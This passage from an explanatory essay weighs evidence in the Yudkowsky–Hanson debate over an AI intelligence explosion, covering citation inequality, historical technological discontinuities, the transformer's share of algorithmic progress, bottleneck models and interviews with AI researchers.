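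Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Moore's law. Engineers cause Moore's law, so faster engineers should speed it up. Kurzweil, by contrast, showed a graph in which computing power kept growing at its old rate long after a $1,000 computer had overtaken the human brain. Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months and the researchers run on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes nine, the one after that takes four and a half, and speeds become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe these numbers, but he does believe that progress would speed up. Researchers who think a million times faster than people would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and it would be odd if they still needed 18 months to design the next chip.

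A critic might answer that nobody has measured the "difficulty" of improving a chip the way we can count transistors, so a theory based on difficulty could be made to predict anything. Yudkowsky accepts that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. Hanson put the chance that the historical series of transitions would not continue as before at between a quarter and a half.

Both sides are partly right, because thinking is only part of the work. Suppose 1.8 of the 18 months in each Moore's law doubling go to manufacturing and testing that faster thinking can't shorten. Researchers who think a million times faster would still need at least 1.8 months, so chips would improve at most ten times faster, not a million. Moore's law would no longer hold, as Yudkowsky says, but the speedup would be limited by manufacturing and testing delays, which engineers can measure today.

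The premise about familiar conditions is therefore weakest for overall trends and stronger for their separate causes, such as the time an experiment takes. It is also doubtful for λ, the returns to adding researchers, because American research effort grew 23-fold over about 80 years, with nothing like a hundredfold increase within a year.

### Large jumps and small steps

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AI advances in unusually large jumps, a question that is easier to check than most of their dispute. If a few big ideas account for most of the progress, one company could get far ahead of the rest, and this would be hard to predict from past trends.

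Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind system that mastered Go without studying human games, as evidence that AI can advance in large jumps. Hanson thought that one big advance, like one big earthquake, should barely change anyone's estimate of how common such events are. When Yudkowsky asked what could change his mind short of the end of the world, Hanson proposed a test based on citations. In most fields, citations are distributed among papers in the same way once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If progress in AI were unusually lumpy, meaning that more of it came from a few big advances, a few AI papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson expected no such difference. According to AI Impacts, he thinks citations show that progress isn't lumpy in any field.

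Newer data are some evidence against Hanson, though none of them fit the test exactly. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how unequally citations are spread in computer science, on a scale from 0 (every paper gets the same number) to 1 (one paper gets them all). The figure was 0.60 until 2017, when the transformer appeared, and then rose to a peak of 0.69. If citations follow their usual distribution, the share going to the top 1% of papers rose from about 13% to 19%. But the figure covers all of computer science, and it groups citations by the year they were made rather than the year the cited paper came out.

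*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) also finds that the most-cited papers pulled further ahead between 2010 and 2019. This may be partly because the field grew, which Hanson's test would correct for. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) finds that citations are more unequal for AI papers than for others in every field examined, but those AI papers seem to be mostly ones that apply AI to other sciences. Hanson also saw a possible flaw in the test. If researchers cite papers according to their rank within a field, the curve will look the same however large the top advance was.

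Records of the technologies themselves avoid this problem. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early it came. If performance stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new machine that reaches 800 units represents 100 years of progress in five, so it came 95 years early.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, studied 38 trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons. Jumps of this size supplied 14% of the progress in an average trend, and 32% of the trends had at least one. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers mostly looked at technologies that someone had suggested as likely cases. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies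 and guessed that about four (8% of the 50) would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had a substantial jump. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the image recognition trend, though that trend was very short. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a score four years ahead of the trend stood out.

Gradual progress can still cause a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly far enough. When one first crossed without stopping in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI could cause a similar jump if it gradually became reliable enough to finish whole projects without a person on hand to correct it. Grace also found that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change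 in this rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate had found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models one at a time to see how much each contributed, and they could account for a gain of 3,360 times:

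| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain | Share of the explained progress |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares are measured in doublings because the gains multiply. By this measure, a single idea supplied most of the progress, which is much lumpier than Hanson expected. But the benefit arrived gradually, as companies bought more computing power. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold in small training runs and 29-fold in larger ones, so one large idea can produce a smooth trend.

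The choice of baseline can also make the trend misleading. If a company trained the same transformer on more chips each year, the transformer's efficiency would seem to rise steadily compared with an LSTM, but wouldn't change compared with the previous year's transformer.

These results come from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way to reach the scale of 2023 models. They also left out most improvements in data and everything developers do after the main training run. Nobody seems to have broken down progress in jet engines or batteries in a similar way, so one dominant idea per decade may be normal. On present evidence, a few ideas probably account for more of AI's progress than Hanson thought, while its performance has improved at least as smoothly as that of other technologies.

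### What sets AI research apart

AI research produces systems that can do AI research, which Yudkowsky considers unlike anything earlier in history. People invented writing and science, which helped them think but left their brains unchanged. An AI that redesigns itself would change the system that does the inventing.

*Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* finds it suspicious to treat AI as an exception. Biologists build better microscopes, and companies reinvest their profits in research, yet neither has grown without limit. However, the idea production function can describe all of these cases without making an exception for AI. Let s be how many times research input doubles when the technology doubles once. Progress then speeds up if

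s × r > 1

A better microscope helps with only a few of a biologist's tasks, so s is small. If s were 0.2, r would have to be above 5. If AI did all the research, s could be about 1, which gives the usual threshold of 1 for r. This difference affects how fast research input grows, but it gives no reason to expect that ideas will stop getting harder to find or that laboratories will stop dividing their work.

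Laboratories can also copy AI systems that do research. Hanson's picture of the future relied on copying, because a company that could copy emulated brains could turn money into skilled workers almost at once. Yudkowsky thought a laboratory would gain more from faster or better minds than from extra ones. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but no number of chimpanzees could replace a human researcher.

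Copying AI researchers affects the limits on parallel work most directly, and it may make one of them worse. In growth models, the difficulty of finding ideas usually depends only on the ideas themselves. Lu and colleagues argue that it also depends on how varied the researchers are. After AlexNet, and again after the transformer, the number of ideas in active use in computer science rose to a new high and then fell, more steeply the second time. More than half of the researchers who changed subfield moved into AI. Structural biology had the same rise and fall after AlphaFold. The measure is crude because it counts every common noun in a paper's summary as an idea, and a noun can disappear because people renamed something. But if crowding into the same topics does use up ideas, a million copies of one model could use them up faster than a million different people.

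Most AI experiments run on computers, which shortens each round of trial and revision and changes which step is slowest. Researchers still need the trials, and small ones can give misleading results, as with the transformer.

AI research is also better suited to being done on a computer than most of the other jobs people hope AI will do. Reed points out that code on the internet is a record of programming itself, whereas text about most other tasks only describes them. For example, Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion, but it doesn't play it very well. Participants at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about how far skill in AI research would carry over to other fields. If AI needs a lot of new data or practice for each field, large effects elsewhere could lag behind the automation of AI research.

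### Patterns that fit any outcome

A sceptic might say that patterns such as Drexler's division into tasks hold everywhere because no evidence could contradict them. Any activity has steps if we describe it finely enough. Some step is always the slowest, even if the whole process becomes a thousand times faster. Diminishing returns are compatible with both an intelligence explosion and a plateau.

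The charge is fair when people state the patterns loosely. A loose pattern can still be useful, for example as a reminder to a manager to look for the next bottleneck, but it can't support a forecast. Each pattern also has a stricter version that could turn out to be false.

| Pattern | Loose version | Result that would count against a stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Division into tasks | Every process has steps | On projects with many connected parts, one undivided agent beats a divided system with the same computing power, and no other agent can take over its half-finished work |
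| Trial and revision | Somebody tests something | Laboratories regularly design full-sized models from theory alone, and the models work the first time |
| Limits on parallel work | Extra agents eventually add less | On one connected project, 10,000 agents make 100 times as much progress in a week as 100 agents |
| Bottlenecks | Some step is always the slowest | Ten times the research labour on the same chips makes software progress five times as fast |
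| Diminishing returns | Ideas run out in the end | Over several doublings of efficiency, each takes no more work than the one before |
| Small steps | Most advances are small | One idea supplies most of a decade's progress in AI, and similar breakdowns of other fields find nothing like it |

The evidence on transformers already provides part of the result described in the last row, but lacks the comparison with other fields. The bottleneck test is strict because, with θ at −1 and labour and computing power equally important at first, a tenfold increase in labour alone should multiply research effort by only 1.8.

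People who expect AI to break the patterns seen in other fields should also say what would prove them wrong. Yudkowsky came close in 2008, when he said he would be "downright indignant" if vastly faster minds made slower progress than human engineers. Laboratories could run a test sooner by multiplying their research labour by ten while their supply of chips grew as before. If progress stayed at its old pace for two years, that would count heavily against an imminent intelligence explosion.

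### Why AI researchers disagree

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Nearly all accepted that AI might one day improve itself, and only two clearly dismissed the idea. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

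Interviewees at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones.

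Where people work may explain some of the split. Company researchers said they had watched one sceptical argument after another fail, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. Academics who believe in one also tend to leave for companies, which need to impress investors. None of this shows which group is right. The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through personal contacts. Opinions may have changed a good deal since 2025.

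When interviewers asked what evidence would change people's minds, people mentioned better coding in eight interviews and demonstrations, such as success in mathematics contests or the discovery of new algorithms, in five. AI has since come to write most of the code at Anthropic and has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but people still argue about an intelligence explosion.

Toner and colleagues found that each side can fit the other's evidence into its own view. Two people can even move further apart after seeing the same result. Suppose an optimist thinks an explosion is 50% likely and a sceptic thinks it is 10% likely. They agree that if an explosion is coming, there is a 95% chance that AI will take over most coding first. But the sceptic thinks coding is easy to automate, and so sees a 90% chance of this even if progress is about to level off, while the optimist sees only a 30% chance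 in that case. If AI then takes over most coding, the optimist should move from 50% to 76%, and the sceptic only from 10% to 10.5%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to about 66.

The optimist and the sceptic need a result that they expect to differ between the two futures, such as whether AI starts to choose good research directions. More data on coding won't help them. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering, through experiments and ideas, up to strategy. They warn that evidence about the top levels may not appear until shortly before full automation. In the meantime, they suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from one level to the next. The optimist and the sceptic could also write down in advance how likely a given result would be in each future. They would then find that they disagree mainly about how hard coding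 is to automate, which they can investigate without waiting for an explosion.
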